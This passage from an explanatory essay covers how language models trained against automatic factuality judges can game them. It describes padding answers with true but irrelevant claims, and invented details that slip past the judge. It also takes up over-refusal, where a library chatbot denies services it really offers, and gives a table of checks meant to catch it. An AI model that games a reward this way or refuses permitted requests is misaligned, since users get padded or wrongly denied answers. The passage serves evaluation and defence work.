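The most accurate model made over 60% more supported claims than the original, but GPT-4o preferred its answers least. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read some of them and found general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Counting correct claims therefore doesn't protect against padding. Adding the quality term lowered accuracy by less than two points, and GPT-4o then slightly preferred the answers to the original model's. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly rewards answers people tend to prefer and penalizes excessive length.

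Chen, Asai and colleagues found the same weakness when they used VeriScore as the reward for Qwen3-8B. False claims fell to 40.6%, nearly as much as with their own reward, but the score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model rates replies to instructions, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under their own reward. They attribute the difference to their reward's single verdict, because a model can't earn partial credit by adding safe statements around an error. However, a false claim still receives the full reward if none of the stored pages contradicts it. Invented details about obscure people are the most likely to go undetected.

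Errors that the judge misses are harder to discover than padding, because they don't appear in its scores. Suppose a model makes 75 errors in dates and 25 in how people and events are related, and the judge catches 90% of the date errors and half of the relationship errors. It reports 80 errors. Training then cuts the date errors to 10 and leaves the relationship errors unchanged. The true total falls by 65%, to 35, while the reported total falls by 73%, to about 21.5. The judge's sensitivity drops from 80% to 61%, because most of the remaining errors are relationship errors, which it catches only half the time. A tester who corrected the new count with the old sensitivity would estimate 27 errors instead of 35.

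One defense is to evaluate with a judge that had no part in the training. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with Qwen3-32B and evaluated long answers with GPT-4.1 models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used Llama models as judges during training, and GPT-4o and the original VeriScore for the final results. Wei and colleagues had three models judge TruthRL's answers on CRAG, and the shares judged wrong were 18.2%, 19.4% and 20.2%. Such agreement makes it unlikely that a model has merely learned one judge's quirks, though it can't rule out errors that all the judges miss.

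Only people checking new answers can find those errors, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues skipped this step because of the expense. They cite an estimate of $4 per long answer, so checking 250 answers each from the old and new models would cost about $2,000, which is a lot for a small laboratory but little for a company about to release a model. The checkers shouldn't know which model wrote each answer, and they should count supported and unsupported claims separately, so that a model can't look better merely by saying less.

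The questions must also be new. Suppose the developers of the library's chatbot have trained the model on errors in which it invented services, such as the offer to book a study room. They can then compare the old and new versions on four kinds of question.

| New questions | A patch | A repair |
|---|---|---|
| The trained cases in other words | May improve | Improve |
| Other services the library doesn't have | Little change | Improve |
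| Services the library does have | May get worse | Stay the same |
| A random sample of visitors' questions | Little change | Improve, if such errors were common |

The third row guards against over-refusal. A chatbot that has learned to deny every service will pass the first two rows, but it will also deny services the library does offer, such as lending books.
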